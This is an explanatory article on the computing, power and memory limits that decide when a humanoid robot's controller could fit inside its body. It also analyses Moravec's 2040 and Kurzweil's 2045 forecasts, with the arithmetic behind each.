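# When a general-purpose robot's control computer could fit inside a human-sized body, and where dates like 2045 come from

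## What it means for a control system to fit inside a human-sized body

A humanoid robot is a machine of roughly human size and shape, with arms, usually legs, cameras and a battery. Its control system is the computer and software that turn sensor readings into motor commands many times a second. Controllers for a single job have run on small computers in factories for decades. The open question is when a controller could do what a person's nervous system does, across the range of things people do with their bodies, on hardware that the robot carries and powers. Since the 1980s, forecasters have predicted dates for this or a similar milestone, often in the 2040s. Matching dates may be a coincidence, because forecasters differ on what counts as general-purpose and what counts as fitting.

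### General-purpose

A general-purpose robot can handle tasks, objects and places that were absent from its training, without retraining. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (2025) defines a task as a spread of starting scenes, an instruction in words, and a test for success or failure. It defines a policy as the function that maps recent camera images and the instruction to the next movement. A robot is general to the degree that one fixed policy keeps passing such tests as scenes, objects and instructions differ more from the training data.

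By this definition, a robot can be very general in one respect and narrow in another. Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, claims in its announcement *Helix* that its robots can pick up thousands of small household items they have never encountered, when asked in ordinary language and with no extra training for the task. That would make them general in the objects they can handle, but picking things up is a small part of what a body does.

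How much computing a robot needs depends largely on how general it has to be. According to *Where Does a Robot Think* (Chiam, Fong and Shan, 2026), an analysis for the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, a policy for one repetitive task involves little planning and fits easily on the robot, while open-ended work needs a large planning model.

### Fitting

To fit inside a human-sized body, a control system has to meet limits on power, heat, volume, weight, memory, response time and price at the same time. Meeting any one of these limits is fairly easy if the system can exceed the others.

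*Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (2026), a survey of the field, describes how a robot's computer and motors draw on the same battery. They also share the robot's capacity to shed heat. A chip turns nearly all the electricity it uses into heat, and it slows itself down if it gets too hot. An image-processing network that starts near 30 frames a second may then settle at a much lower rate, which disrupts the timing of the robot's movements. A short demonstration can end before this slowdown appears. *Humanoid Factors* (2026) treats energy, computing and heat as a trilemma because a bigger computer needs a bigger battery and more cooling, and both add mass that the motors have to carry.

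Space is also limited. According to Figure's *F.03 Battery Development*, the battery of the company's first robot fitted only in an external backpack. Two generations later, the battery sits inside the torso, where its case also serves as part of the robot's structure, and the computer has to fit around it. Price matters too, because the manufacturer pays for a computer in every robot it builds. Chiam and colleagues argue that this reverses the usual order of design in AI, with engineers choosing the hardware first and then building a model that it can run.

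### Operations, parameters and memory

The standard measure of computing speed is FLOP/s, floating-point operations (additions or multiplications of numbers) per second. A FLOP/s figure means little without its precision, the number of bits that each number occupies. Many AI chips do about twice as many operations per second each time the precision halves, so one chip can have several valid ratings, with its 4-bit rating about four times its 16-bit one. Older forecasts use MIPS, millions of instructions per second, which converts to FLOP/s only roughly.

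Energy efficiency is computing speed per unit of power, in FLOP/s per watt. A chip that delivers 10¹² FLOP/s per watt at 16-bit precision gives 10¹⁴ FLOP/s on 100 W.

Most current general-purpose robot controllers are neural networks, and many are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into movements. Chiam and colleagues put most leading robot models between 5 and 14 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns, compared with trillions for the largest language models. The memory a model needs depends on its parameter count and its precision, the number of bits used to store each parameter. Seven billion parameters take 14 GB at 16 bits and 3.5 GB at 4 bits. Storing a model at lower precision is called quantisation.

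Training, the process that finds a model's parameters, can happen anywhere and use as much power as its owner will pay for. Only the hardware for inference, which is running the finished model, has to fit in the body. Inference can take far less computation than training. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a balance controller trained on over 1,000 hours of human motion data and in more than 200,000 parallel simulated environments. The controller itself is a network of 10 million parameters. Running it a thousand times a second, at two operations per parameter, takes about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, a light load for a current chip.

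For the large models FLOP/s alone does not settle the speed. A chip also has to fetch the parameters from memory, and the rate at which it can do so is its memory bandwidth. Jiang, Clemons and colleagues (2026), in *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?*, a study from the chipmaker NVIDIA, estimate the time for each operation in a model as the longer of two times:

time = max (operations ÷ FLOP/s, bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth)

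Suppose a chip does 10¹⁴ FLOP/s at 16 bits and reads 200 GB a second, and a 7-billion-parameter model produces its output one token (a small unit of data) at a time. Each token takes about 14 billion operations, which the chip could finish in 0.14 ms, but reading the model's 14 GB of parameters takes 70 ms. The arithmetic units are idle almost the whole time, so a chip with ten times the FLOP/s would be no faster. If the model instead takes in a scene as 800 tokens of images and text at once, the input size that Jiang and colleagues assume for a two-armed robot with three cameras, one reading of the parameters serves all 800 tokens. The operations then take about 112 ms, longer than the 70 ms read, so FLOP/s becomes the limit.

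Real robot models do both kinds of work. *Characterizing Vision-Language-Action Models across XPUs* (2026) finds that computing speed limits the first phase, seeing and interpreting, while memory limits the second, generating actions. The formula gives a best-case speed. Jiang and colleagues found that a carefully tuned program on a desktop graphics chip reached 73 to 83% of that speed.

Moving data takes energy as well as time. Adding two 32-bit numbers may take about 20 femtojoules and fetching them from memory about 1.3 nanojoules, roughly 64,000 times as much, according to figures that *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* takes from earlier work. So a forecast that extrapolates peak FLOP/s per watt will be too optimistic for any controller whose speed is limited by fetching parameters from memory. Quantisation reduces both the energy and the time, because fewer bits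 have to move.

### Fast control and slow planning

A robot that responds late acts on a scene that has already changed. *Beyond LLM Serving* (Jung, Moon and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Korean institute KAIST, gives about 33 ms as the time available for each control step when a robot handles objects in close contact. In its tests, four current models took between 304 and 2,603 ms per inference on a Jetson AGX Orin, a computer made for robots, and a dropped cup falls about 45 cm in the shortest of those times.

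Designers get around this in two ways. One is to have the model put out a short sequence of future movements, called an action chunk, which the robot works through while the model computes the next. The later movements in each chunk are therefore based on an old picture. In 43,200 simulated episodes, Jung and colleagues found that overlapping inference with movement made the robots up to 3.9 times as fast but cut their success rate by up to 56 percentage points, with the drop varying widely between models.

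The other way is to divide the controller into layers. Figure's controller has three: a slow layer interprets the scene and the instruction, a faster one sets targets for every joint 200 times a second, and the small balance network described above corrects posture and contact forces 1,000 times a second. Choosing a cupboard for the plates can wait half a second, but walking and grasping need the faster rates because a foot that lands badly or a grip that slips leaves only a few hundredths of a second for a correction.

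The large model needs an intermediate update rate. *ActionFlow* (2025) puts the accepted minimum for avoiding obstacles or working beside people at 10 updates a second, and reports that a 7-billion-parameter model managed 3 on a Jetson AGX Orin, even at 4-bit precision. Jiang and colleagues also consider 10 a second acceptable, and call 100 high performance. Parameter count is a poor predictor of whether a model will reach such rates. In *VLA-HWBench* (2026), it explained at most 15% of the variation in response time between models, and the number of passes a model makes to generate an action was a much better predictor. World action models, which generate video of the predicted future and derive the movement from it, need especially many passes.

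### Two power budgets: 20 W and 100 W

Forecasts that start from biology use the power of the human brain, usually given as 20 W. This power can be calculated from measured oxygen consumption. According to the review *Synapses*, a 1.4 kg adult brain consumes about 49 mL of oxygen a minute, out of 250 mL for the whole resting body. The body releases about 20 kJ from food for each litre of oxygen it uses, so the brain runs on about 16 W and the whole resting body on about 84 W. *The Natural Science Underlying Big History* calculates 20 W from a consumption of 400 kcal a day, and Wang (2026) uses the same figure in *How does the brain do more with less energy?* Some authors give figures as low as 12 W. These differences are small compared with the other uncertainties in the forecasts, some of which span powers of ten.

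It is less clear how much of the brain's 20 W a machine with the same abilities would need. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* (2025) reports a review by the neuroscientist Sharna Jamadar and colleagues in which effortful mental tasks raised the brain's energy use by only 5% over rest. At least half of the total goes to holding the voltages that keep neurons ready to fire. Levy and Calvert (2021) calculated in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex* that communication within the cortex takes 35 times as much energy as computation. The 20 W is what a living organ needs to run, and a machine would not have to copy every function that uses this energy, though it may well be much less efficient at the functions it shares with the brain.

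The second budget, 100 W, is a round engineering figure for the power a full-sized humanoid can spare for computing today after running its motors and sensors. The two robot computers in the tests by Jung and colleagues have power ranges of 15 to 60 W and 70 to 130 W. A 20 W budget requires five times the energy efficiency of a 100 W budget, or 2.3 more doublings. If efficiency doubled every two years, the 20 W machine would arrive almost five years after the 100 W one.

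A battery example shows why the budget cannot simply grow. Take a humanoid with a 2 kWh battery that spends 300 W on motion:

| Computer | Total draw | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 W (human brain) | 320 W | 6.25 hours |
| 100 W (reference budget) | 400 W | 5 hours |
| 130 W (upper end of a present robot computer) | 430 W | about 4.7 hours |
| 1,300 W (data-centre chip) | 1,600 W | 1.25 hours |

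The battery size and chip powers follow Chiam and colleagues, and the 300 W for motion is in line with the "few hundred watts" they give for a whole humanoid. Figure states that its current robot runs for five hours on 2.3 kWh, an average of 460 W, which is close to the third row. Chiam and colleagues write that a data-centre chip would drain the battery in minutes, and on these numbers it would take 75 minutes. Liquid cooling, which the chip needs, would shorten that because the robot would have to carry and power equipment to remove 1.3 kW of heat, about the output of a small electric heater.

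With a smaller battery, even 100 W of computing shortens the running time a lot. The humanoid in *Stay Seated* (2026) drew a total of 111 W while standing, measured over one minute. At that rate, its 421 Wh battery would last 3.8 hours. Another 100 W of computing would reduce that to 2 hours.

### Four events that a date can refer to

A prediction that computers will match the brain by a certain year may mean that a computer with enough FLOP/s to do what a brain does will exist somewhere, even if it fills a building. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* reports that the supercomputer Frontier performs 1.685 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s at 64-bit precision on 21 MW. Whether this equals a brain depends on estimates that differ by several powers of ten, and the article questions whether FLOP/s is a sensible measure of a nervous system. In *Energetics of the brain and AI*, Sandberg (2016)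 warns that anyone who assumes a number of operations for the brain and calculates energy use from it can get any answer they want. He gives the example of the physicist Lawrence Krauss, who estimated that a computer equal to a brain would need 10 terawatts. At the energy ordinary computers use per operation, that implied 4 × 10²⁰ operations a second, more than most estimates of the brain's computing allow.

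The prediction may instead mean that such computing becomes affordable. The relevant trend is then price-performance, the FLOP/s that a dollar buys. Such a forecast needs no assumption about a robot's battery, because the robot's owner can rent time on a computer in a data centre.

Computers must become more energy-efficient to run within a body's power budget. If the yardstick is Frontier, which uses 21 MW, efficiency must rise 210,000-fold to reach 100 W and about a million-fold to reach 20 W. Of the events considered here, reaching the needed efficiency is the closest to what "fit" means, but a chip that meets the power limit could still read its memory too slowly or be too expensive to put in every robot.

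The fourth event is the arrival of software that uses the computing to control a body at human level. It could come long after the hardware, because the software also requires training data and a method. It could also come first, because a controller does not have to perform as many operations as a brain, and a robot that uses a large model over a network could work at human level before that model fits inside it.

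The forecasts from 1988 to 2026 differ in which of these four events they date. Several date more than one, including the earliest, Hans Moravec's, which links the price of computing to the robot's abilities.

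## Moravec's forecasts, 1988 to 2009: a human-level robot by 2040

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, spent much of his career trying to make mobile robots see. Around 1980 the Stanford Cart, a wheeled robot guided by a camera, took five hours to cover 30 metres, as Moravec (2000) recalls in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*. He came to believe that such robots mainly lacked computing power, and he calculated how much they would need and when it would be cheap.

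Moravec first published the forecast in his book *Mind Children* (1988) and reworked it for the next twenty years. He predicted that a computer with the power of a human brain would cost about $1,000 in the 2020s or by 2030, and that a robot with human abilities would follow by 2040.

### From a retina to a brain

The calculation starts with the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understand it better than most of the nervous system, and robot-vision programs do part of the same work, which is to find edges and movement in an image. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) counts about a million small image regions, with about ten detections of an edge or a movement in each region every second. A program needs about 100 computer instructions for one detection. The retina's work therefore comes to:

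1,000,000 regions × 10 detections a second × 100 instructions = 10⁹ instructions a second = 1,000 MIPS

He then assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much computing for its size. The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimates its computing power at about 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second. In *Rise of the Robots*, a magazine article written in 1999, Moravec scales by weight instead. He counts only the layer of the retina that processes images, which weighs 0.02 grams. A 1,500-gram brain is 75,000 times heavier, and he rounds the resulting 75 million MIPS up to 100 million.

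Moravec's figure of 100 million MIPS, divided among 100 billion neurons, gives each neuron 1,000 instructions per second. He concedes that this is probably too few to simulate a neuron, which can fire 1,000 finely timed pulses per second. The figure assumes efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together.

Moravec's estimate depends heavily on scaling by size. He gives the retina about 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of 1,000. Had he scaled by the number of neurons, he would have estimated the brain at 1 million MIPS, a hundredth of his figure. If computing power doubles every 18 months, a factor of 100 moves the date by ten years. The image-processing layer is a fifth of the retina's thickness, and counting the whole thickness would lower the estimate to about 15 million MIPS. In the 2000 article, Moravec puts a detection at "a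 few hundred" instructions, which would raise the estimate. He calls the step from retina to brain a "risky extrapolation" that has to do until there is something better.

Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions per position, so at chess Deep Blue was worth about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. He argues that Kasparov could plausibly apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to something as unnatural as chess, which would make the two about equal, as they were. The check is weak because there is no independent evidence that the fraction was a thirtieth. If the brain's capacity were 10 million MIPS, the result would fit just as well with Kasparov applying about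 a third of it.

Moravec also estimated the brain's memory at 100 million megabytes, or 100 terabytes, allowing one byte for each of its 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. That is one megabyte per MIPS, about the ratio he saw in ordinary computers. A machine with this ratio takes about a second to run through its whole memory once.

### The price of a brain-sized computer

The requirement in *Mind Children* was ten times lower, at 10 trillion operations a second. At the existing rate of progress, Moravec expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach this speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030. The price would fall 10,000-fold in about twenty years, halving about every 18 months.

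Ten years later the requirement had gone up tenfold, but the date had moved slightly earlier, to the 2020s. Faster growth made up the difference. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, a summary of a chapter from his second book, writes that computing power doubled every two years from the 1950s to the 1970s, every 18 months in the 1980s, and every year by the late 1990s. The forecast is quite sensitive to which of these rates continues. The computers available to AI programs in 1998 ran at about 500 MIPS by his account, so they had to become 200,000 times as fast, which takes 17.6 doublings:

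| Doubling time | Year in which 500 MIPS becomes 100 million |
|---|---|
| 1 year | about 2016 |
| 18 months | about 2024 |
| 2 years | about 2033 |

Moravec wrote that his forecast of the 2020s followed from "the present rate". On these numbers, it follows from a rate closer to that of the 1980s, so the forecast left some room for a slowdown.

Moravec chose the $1,000 threshold for an economic reason. The largest supercomputers of 1998 could already do a few million MIPS, and he expected their successors to exceed the brain within about a decade. But he thought nobody would use a machine worth tens of millions of dollars to do what any person can do while physicists needed it for simulations. Human-like machines would make sense, in his view, only once their computers cost less than hiring people. This date is therefore for affordable computing, in the sense used in the previous section.

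### Four generations of robots

*Rise of the Robots* uses the growth of computing to forecast a series of robots, each with the brainpower of a different animal. Moravec calls them universal robots because each would do many jobs, as a personal computer does.

| Generation | MIPS | What the robot can do | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard | 5,000 | Almost any simple chore that someone has programmed | 2010 |
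| Mouse | 100,000 | Adapts, and learns from success and failure | none given; about 2019 at steady growth |
| Monkey | 5 million | Learns quickly by rehearsing tasks in a simulation | none given; about 2031 at steady growth |
| Human | 100 million | Abstracts and generalises | 2040 |

The first generation would be as big as a person and able to vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the rubbish, but it would fail in any situation its program did not cover. The second would have software that issues a positive signal for results such as finishing a job fast and a negative one for results such as breaking something. Over many repetitions, the robot would come to favour the ways of working that led to positive signals. The third would contain a simulator of its surroundings, including the people in them. If someone asked why there are candles on the table, the robot could consult the simulator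 and answer that its owner likes candlelit dinners. The fourth would add reasoning programs descended from the theorem provers and expert systems of the time.

Moravec gives dates only for the lizard and human levels. Between them, computing power rises from 5,000 to 100 million MIPS, a factor of 20,000, or 14.3 doublings. Over 30 years, that is one doubling every 2.1 years. At this steady rate, computing power would reach the mouse level in 2019 and the monkey level in 2031, within a year of the 2020 and 2030 that even ten-year spacing would give.

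A doubling time of 2.1 years is longer than any that Moravec reports for computers since the Second World War. The robots in the table therefore fall further and further behind the computers on the market.

### Why the robot comes later than its computer

From the beginning, Moravec's forecasts put the robot later than the cheap computer. *Mind Children* put the computer at 2030, but it described the robot that would work alongside people "in half a century", about 2038, as having perception and movement comparable to a person's. By 1995 the robot's date had become 2040. Moravec told Wired magazine that year that by 2040 there would be no job that people could do better than robots, according to a collection of predictions kept by Elon University.

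Moravec never derives the 2040 date from a formula, but his articles contain several reasons for a delay, including a more cautious view of the hardware. In 1999 he wrote that a typical personal computer was a million times too weak and that closing the gap would take 30 or 40 years, which gives a date between 2029 and 2039. A millionfold increase is about 20 doublings, so he was allowing 18 months to two years for each, although he put the doubling time at that point at one year. A year later he shortened the wait to two or three decades but kept his forecast of a lizard-level robot at 2010.

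Another reason is that a robot does not get the fastest computer on the market. In 1999 a speed of 1,000 MIPS was just appearing in expensive desktop machines, and Moravec expected it to take a few years to reach laptops and other computers small and cheap enough for robots. His own test robot had to carry an Apple laptop and exchange data by radio with a faster desktop machine elsewhere. This is the closest the articles come to discussing what fits inside a body. They give no power budget and treat a robot's computer as equivalent to a desktop computer from a few years earlier. With the two power budgets from the previous section, 10¹⁴ instructions per second would require 10¹² instructions per second per watt at 100 W and 5 × 10¹² at 20 W.

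Moravec observed that commercial robots tend to use techniques about a decade after these first work in a laboratory, because customers demand reliability. Buyers rejected robots that ran perfectly for a month and then got stuck in a corner or fell down the stairs, but accepted ones that lasted six months between failures. He also expected each generation of robots to pay for the next. Sales of industrial vehicles would fund robot vacuum cleaners, which would lead to cleaning robots with arms, and so on up to the universal robot. Cheap hardware would not shorten most of this development. Building the third generation's simulators alone would take thousands of programmers.

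### Moravec's paradox

Moravec had also noticed that perception and movement, which people find easy, are harder for computers than reasoning, which people find hard. This observation is now known as Moravec's paradox. Computers beat people at arithmetic from the start and did respectably at logic and board games, but they took hours to see a few wooden blocks and pick them up.

His explanation starts with evolution. Animals that saw and moved badly did not survive, so hundreds of millions of years of selection have made the brain extremely good at both, while longhand calculation is too recent for selection to have improved it in the same way. He argues that this history misleads people about how much computing each task takes. In Moravec's account, a person doing sums uses tens of billions of neurons to process about one digit a second. The same tissue, rewired into 10 billion arithmetic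 circuits each doing 100 calculations a second, would have been a million times faster than early computers. Those computers looked powerful because researchers compared them with people at a task that people do very badly.

An AI researcher who judged the brain by its performance at logic could believe that a computer of the 1970s was already fast enough. The retina matters so much to the forecast because judging the brain by vision rules out that belief.

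Moravec pictures human abilities as a landscape slowly flooded by advancing computer performance. Arithmetic and rote memorisation lie in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the highest peaks. In 1998 he thought that, at the rate of the time, the water would cover the peaks within another half century, or by about 2048. A robot that controls a body as well as a person does would need both locomotion and hand-eye coordination, so it would arrive near the end of the process even if the computing is already cheap.

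### Objections and Moravec's answers

Many AI researchers thought the obstacle was software. John McCarthy, a founder of the field and a supervisor of Moravec's doctorate, thought the computers were adequate but programmers had yet to find the right program. Half a century of work had produced machines that could barely match an insect, so some researchers expected human-level machines to take centuries.

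Moravec replied that AI had benefited from much less progress in computing over the half century than it seemed. Computers became about 100,000 times as powerful between 1960 and 1990, but AI programs ran at about 1 MIPS throughout, because the money available for machines fell as quickly as their prices. By Moravec's account, researchers used $10 million machines in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 machines in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. The power available to AI programs began to rise only in the 1990s, and within a few years programs were reading text, recognising speech and steering vehicles. In 1995 a van called Navlab V crossed the United States, driving itself more than 95% of the way under the control of a 25-MIPS laptop.

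That history is good evidence that too little computing can hold software back, but weaker evidence for the claim Moravec's forecast depended on, that the software will follow once there is enough computing. He also argued that brains evolved in small steps without any theory of intelligence, so engineers could develop robot intelligence the same way, using the history of animals as a guide. He accepted that it would count against him if robots had enough computing to match the whole brain but still lacked some animal or human skill, because brains must then have some ability that computers lack. This test is useful, although robots could fail it for a simpler reason, such as missing training data.

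MIPS is also an imprecise unit, because the amount of work one instruction does varies with the kind of computer. Deep Blue was worth 3 million MIPS at chess because its chips were specialized for the game, while its general-purpose part managed only about 1,000. Moravec rated every machine and animal by the smallest general-purpose computer that could imitate it. This makes them comparable, but the rating depends on how efficient the imitating program is. If an edge detector needed 10 instructions where Moravec's needed 100, the estimated computing power needed to match the brain would fall by a factor of ten.

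A last group of critics doubted that chips would keep improving. Moravec pointed out that engineers had raised the same doubt in the mid-1970s, when the smallest features on a chip measured about 3 micrometres. They gave detailed reasons why progress would soon stop, but it then sped up. He expected new components based on quantum effects to start replacing ordinary transistors once those reached their limits.

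### The record so far

The hardware forecast has held up well as a forecast of operations per dollar. *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (2026), a list the writer Gwern Branwen prepared for a journalist's interview, calls the prediction of about 10 trillion operations a second for $1,000 by the 2030s "remarkably accurate". The date for reaching the later, higher figure of 10¹⁴ depends on the precision of the operations. Moravec describes an instruction as something like adding two ten-digit numbers, which takes about 33 bits, so a 32-bit operation is the nearest modern equivalent. Many AI chips are about eight times as fast at 4 bits as at 32. At one doubling every 18 months, such chips would pass 10¹⁴ at 4 bits four and a half years before they did at 32.

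Memory is further from the forecast. The 7-billion-parameter robot model from the previous section takes 14 GB at 16 bits. Moravec's 100 terabytes is about 7,000 times as much, and a chip that reads 200 GB a second would need over eight minutes to read it all once, while he assumed one second. Either the brain's abilities need much less memory than he thought, or a brain-equivalent computer needs large, fast memory as well as cheap operations.

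Seegrid, a company Moravec helped to found, built robots with the computing power he had forecast for the 2010 lizard before that date, but they could not do the broad range of chores. It had sold its first dozen by late 2007. These "tuggers", which pull loads through warehouses, ran at about 5,000 MIPS, the figure the 1999 article had given for the lizard. A tugger could learn a route from a single guided walk and retrace it using cameras, without wires in the floor, but it could not yet find a load, pick it up or put it down. The Roomba, the best-known household robot of those years, moved at random and could get trapped in clutter.

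Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots*, the 2008 revision of the article, raises the requirement for a lizard-level robot to 20,000 MIPS and keeps the date of 2010, then only two years away. It also raises the computing power needed to guide a robot reliably through unfamiliar surroundings from 1,000 to 10,000 MIPS. The figure for a human-level robot and the date of 2040 stay the same. The article gives no reason for the increases, but a tenfold revision of one of the lowest estimates casts some doubt on the higher ones, which nobody had yet been able to test.

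The evidence on Moravec's forecast of a mouse-level robot by 2020 is less direct. Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the company that makes the Roomba, publishes dated predictions and reviews them every January. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A leading roboticist punctures the hype about self-driving cars* (2026), he sees no general-purpose robot in sight that can help old people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed. He expects no robot that seems as intelligent and attentive as a dog before 2048. Brooks is a well-known sceptic, and both tests are harder than Moravec's for the mouse. Still, if robots that owners could train for new household jobs had arrived in 2020, the problem of helping old people would be at least partly solved.

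A shortage of computing power can hardly explain the delay. The 7-billion-parameter model in *ActionFlow*, which updates three times a second on a robot's own computer, does about 3 × 10¹³ operations a second if it processes 800 tokens per update. If each operation counts as one instruction, which is generous for low-precision arithmetic, that equals the computing power Moravec assigned to 300 mice or six monkeys. This is awkward by his own standard, because the robot has more computing power than either animal but lacks many of its skills. It shows that computing power alone is a poor guide to when a robot will reach each level, though it doesn't show that brains contain some missing principle.

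Moravec was right about where robots would learn. In 1998 he expected big computers at the factory, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as those in the robots, to process the training data and copy the results into every machine, and robot makers now work in much this way. The simulated rehearsal that he reserved for monkey-level robots is also already in use. Figure, for example, uses it to train the balance controller on its humanoids, though it does so before the robots are delivered.

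Moravec was wrong about how human-level AI would be built. Infobae's *En 1988 anticipó inteligencia artificial de nivel humano en 2028* (2026), which summarises a long profile in New York magazine, reports that he expected engineers to design an AI's modules by hand. He regarded the neural networks that Geoffrey Hinton was working on, a few metres from his office, as a dead end. Dan Kagan-Kans, who wrote the profile, doubts Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power and finds the extrapolation crude, but still concludes that the prediction ended up on target. Asked whether it still holds, Moravec said that things are more or less on track. Both are discussing the prediction for 2028, which Infobae presents as the year when AI would match people. In the book, that date comes from a chart of computing power, and the human-level robot comes a decade later.

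Neural networks have also gained abilities in a different order from Moravec's four generations. He put abstract reasoning last because he thought a machine's symbols would mean nothing until a simulator connected them to physical things. Language models now write programs and reason well without a body. *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* asks whether this invalidates his belief that human-level intelligence needs one. The result still fits Moravec's paradox, since reasoning has again proved easier for machines than handling objects.

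It is too early to tell whether Moravec's 2040 forecast is right. He allowed 30 years between a lizard-level robot, able to do almost any simple chore, and a human-level one. If the first lizard-level robot appeared in 2026, his schedule would put the human-level robot in 2056. That assumes robots have to go through the stages in order. A robot maker that starts with a model that already reasons may be able to skip some stages, and the time left would then depend mainly on how fast machines learn to see and move.

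## Kurzweil's 2045 and the projects that took up the date, 2005 to 2024

The year 2045 is famous mainly because of Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who worked on text and speech recognition and later joined Google. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted that computers would reach human intelligence by 2029 and that the Singularity would come in 2045, with machine intelligence exceeding all human intelligence by so much that it would transform human life. Like Moravec, he combined an estimate of the brain's computing power with a price trend. But he chose 2045 as the year when all the computers made in one year would have a billion times the computing power of all human brains together, rather than the year when one computer would match one brain.

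### Three estimates of the brain

Kurzweil measures computing in calculations per second and does not specify their numerical precision. He uses three estimates of the brain's computing power, each scaled up from a program that does the work of a small region. One is Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴ calculations per second, based on the retina.

Another estimate comes from Lloyd Watts, an engineer who built software models of human hearing. He estimated that a program needs 10¹¹ calculations per second to locate sounds as well as a person does. The brain regions that do this contain at least 0.1% of the brain's neurons, so the whole brain would need up to 1,000 times as much, again 10¹⁴. The highest estimate comes from a University of Texas simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum, a region that helps to coordinate movement. The simulation took 10⁸ calculations per second, or 10,000 per neuron.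 At that rate, the brain's 10¹¹ neurons would need 10¹⁵ calculations per second.

Kurzweil takes the agreement between these figures as a sign that they are about right, and he adopts 10¹⁶ to be cautious. The agreement is weaker than it looks, because Moravec's estimate is scaled by weight and the other two by number of neurons. Scaling Moravec's retina figure by neurons would give 10¹² for the whole brain, and the three estimates would then differ by a factor of 1,000.

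The figure of 10¹⁶ is for a machine with human abilities in general. Copying a particular person's mind would, in Kurzweil's view, require a simulation of every connection between neurons:

10¹⁴ connections × 100 signals a second × 1,000 calculations per signal = 10¹⁹ calculations a second

### A price curve that steepens

For the price trend, Kurzweil plotted 49 computing machines of the twentieth century by how many instructions per second they gave for $1,000, adjusted for inflation. Price-performance took three years to double at the start of the century, two years in the middle and about one year by 2005. He therefore expected the doubling time to keep shrinking. In an appendix, he fits this formula to the data:

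log₁₀ (calculations per second for $1,000) = 6 × 3.4^(t/100) − 11

Here t is the number of years since 1900. For 2023, 3.4 to the power of 1.23 is about 4.5, so the formula gives 16, which means $1,000 buys 10¹⁶ calculations per second. The implied doubling time falls from about 14 months in 2005 to 8 months in 2045.

The book's main text gives slightly different dates for the same milestone. It projects 10¹⁶ calculations per second for $1,000 by 2025, or by around 2020 if programmers use specialised chips and the idle time of other people's computers on the Internet.

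### The calculation behind 2045

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, reconstructs the rest of the argument in its article *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. Kurzweil assumes 10 billion people whose brains each perform 10¹⁶ calculations per second, or 10²⁶ in total. He expects the world to spend $1 trillion a year on computing by 2030, enough for a billion purchases of $1,000.

| | Early 2030s | Mid-2040s |
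|---|---|---|
| Calculations per second for $1,000 | 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ |
| Purchases of $1,000 in a year | 10⁹ | 10⁹ |
| Computing power made in a year | 10²⁶ | 10³⁵ |
| Compared with all human brains | equal | a billion times as much |

The often-quoted figure of 10²⁶ for $1,000 means that a single cheap computer would match the whole of humanity.

The book's figures are not fully consistent. Going from 10¹⁷ in about 2032 to 10²⁶ in 2045 requires doubling every five months, which is faster than the appendix's formula gives at any point before 2045. That formula gives about 2.4 × 10²⁴ for 2045 and reaches 10²⁶ in 2049. By the formula, the computers made in 2045 would have 24 million times the power of all human brains, not a billion times. Kurzweil also writes that $1,000 will buy the equivalent of about 1,000 brains by 2030, or 10¹⁹, which is a hundred times his figure for the early 2030s. These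 discrepancies move the date by only a few years, but they show that 2045 is a rounded judgement.

The choice of a billion matters more. Kurzweil predicts that in the early 2030s the world will add as much computing power each year as all of humanity has, but he considers this too small a change to count as the Singularity. AI Impacts points out that it is unclear why this wouldn't cause a profound disruption if a billion times as much would. If he had chosen a million, his formula would give a date around 2042 instead of 2049.

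The same critique notes that Kurzweil compares the computers made in one year with all living brains, when the relevant total is all the computers in use. If computers last several years, that total is a few times larger than one year's output, which makes little difference on this scale.

### What 2045 and 2029 leave out

This calculation sets no limit on a computer's power use, volume or weight, so the trillion dollars could all go into data centres. To carry one brain's worth of computing on Kurzweil's estimate, a robot would need a computer that performs 10¹⁴ calculations per second per watt on a 100 W budget, or 5 × 10¹⁴ on 20 W.

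The $1,000 computer of 2045 would be far harder to power. An ordinary computer erases information as it works, and erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. At 10²⁶ calculations per second, even if each erased only one bit, the computer would draw nearly 300 kW, 3,000 times the 100 W budget. Kurzweil knew about this limit and proposed reversible computing, in which a machine keeps its intermediate results and then runs the calculation backwards, so that it erases almost nothing. Such machines could in principle use much less energy, but his 2045 figure for $1,000 comes from the price curve and does not depend on anyone building one.

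Kurzweil expects human-level AI in 2029, when he thinks a computer will pass the Turing test, in which judges question a hidden correspondent and try to tell whether it is a person or a machine. He thought the hardware for a human-level machine would cost $1,000 by around 2020 and the software would take about ten years longer. The software would come from reverse engineering the brain, helped by scanners whose resolution was doubling every year. AI Impacts objects that he never works out how many years of such progress the software would need.

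The Turing test also doesn't require a body, so a machine could pass it without being able to pick up a cup. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), Kurzweil has repeatedly made the broader prediction that by 2029 AI will match people at everything they can do. Taken literally, that includes physical work, but the AI could do that work by controlling a robot from a data centre.

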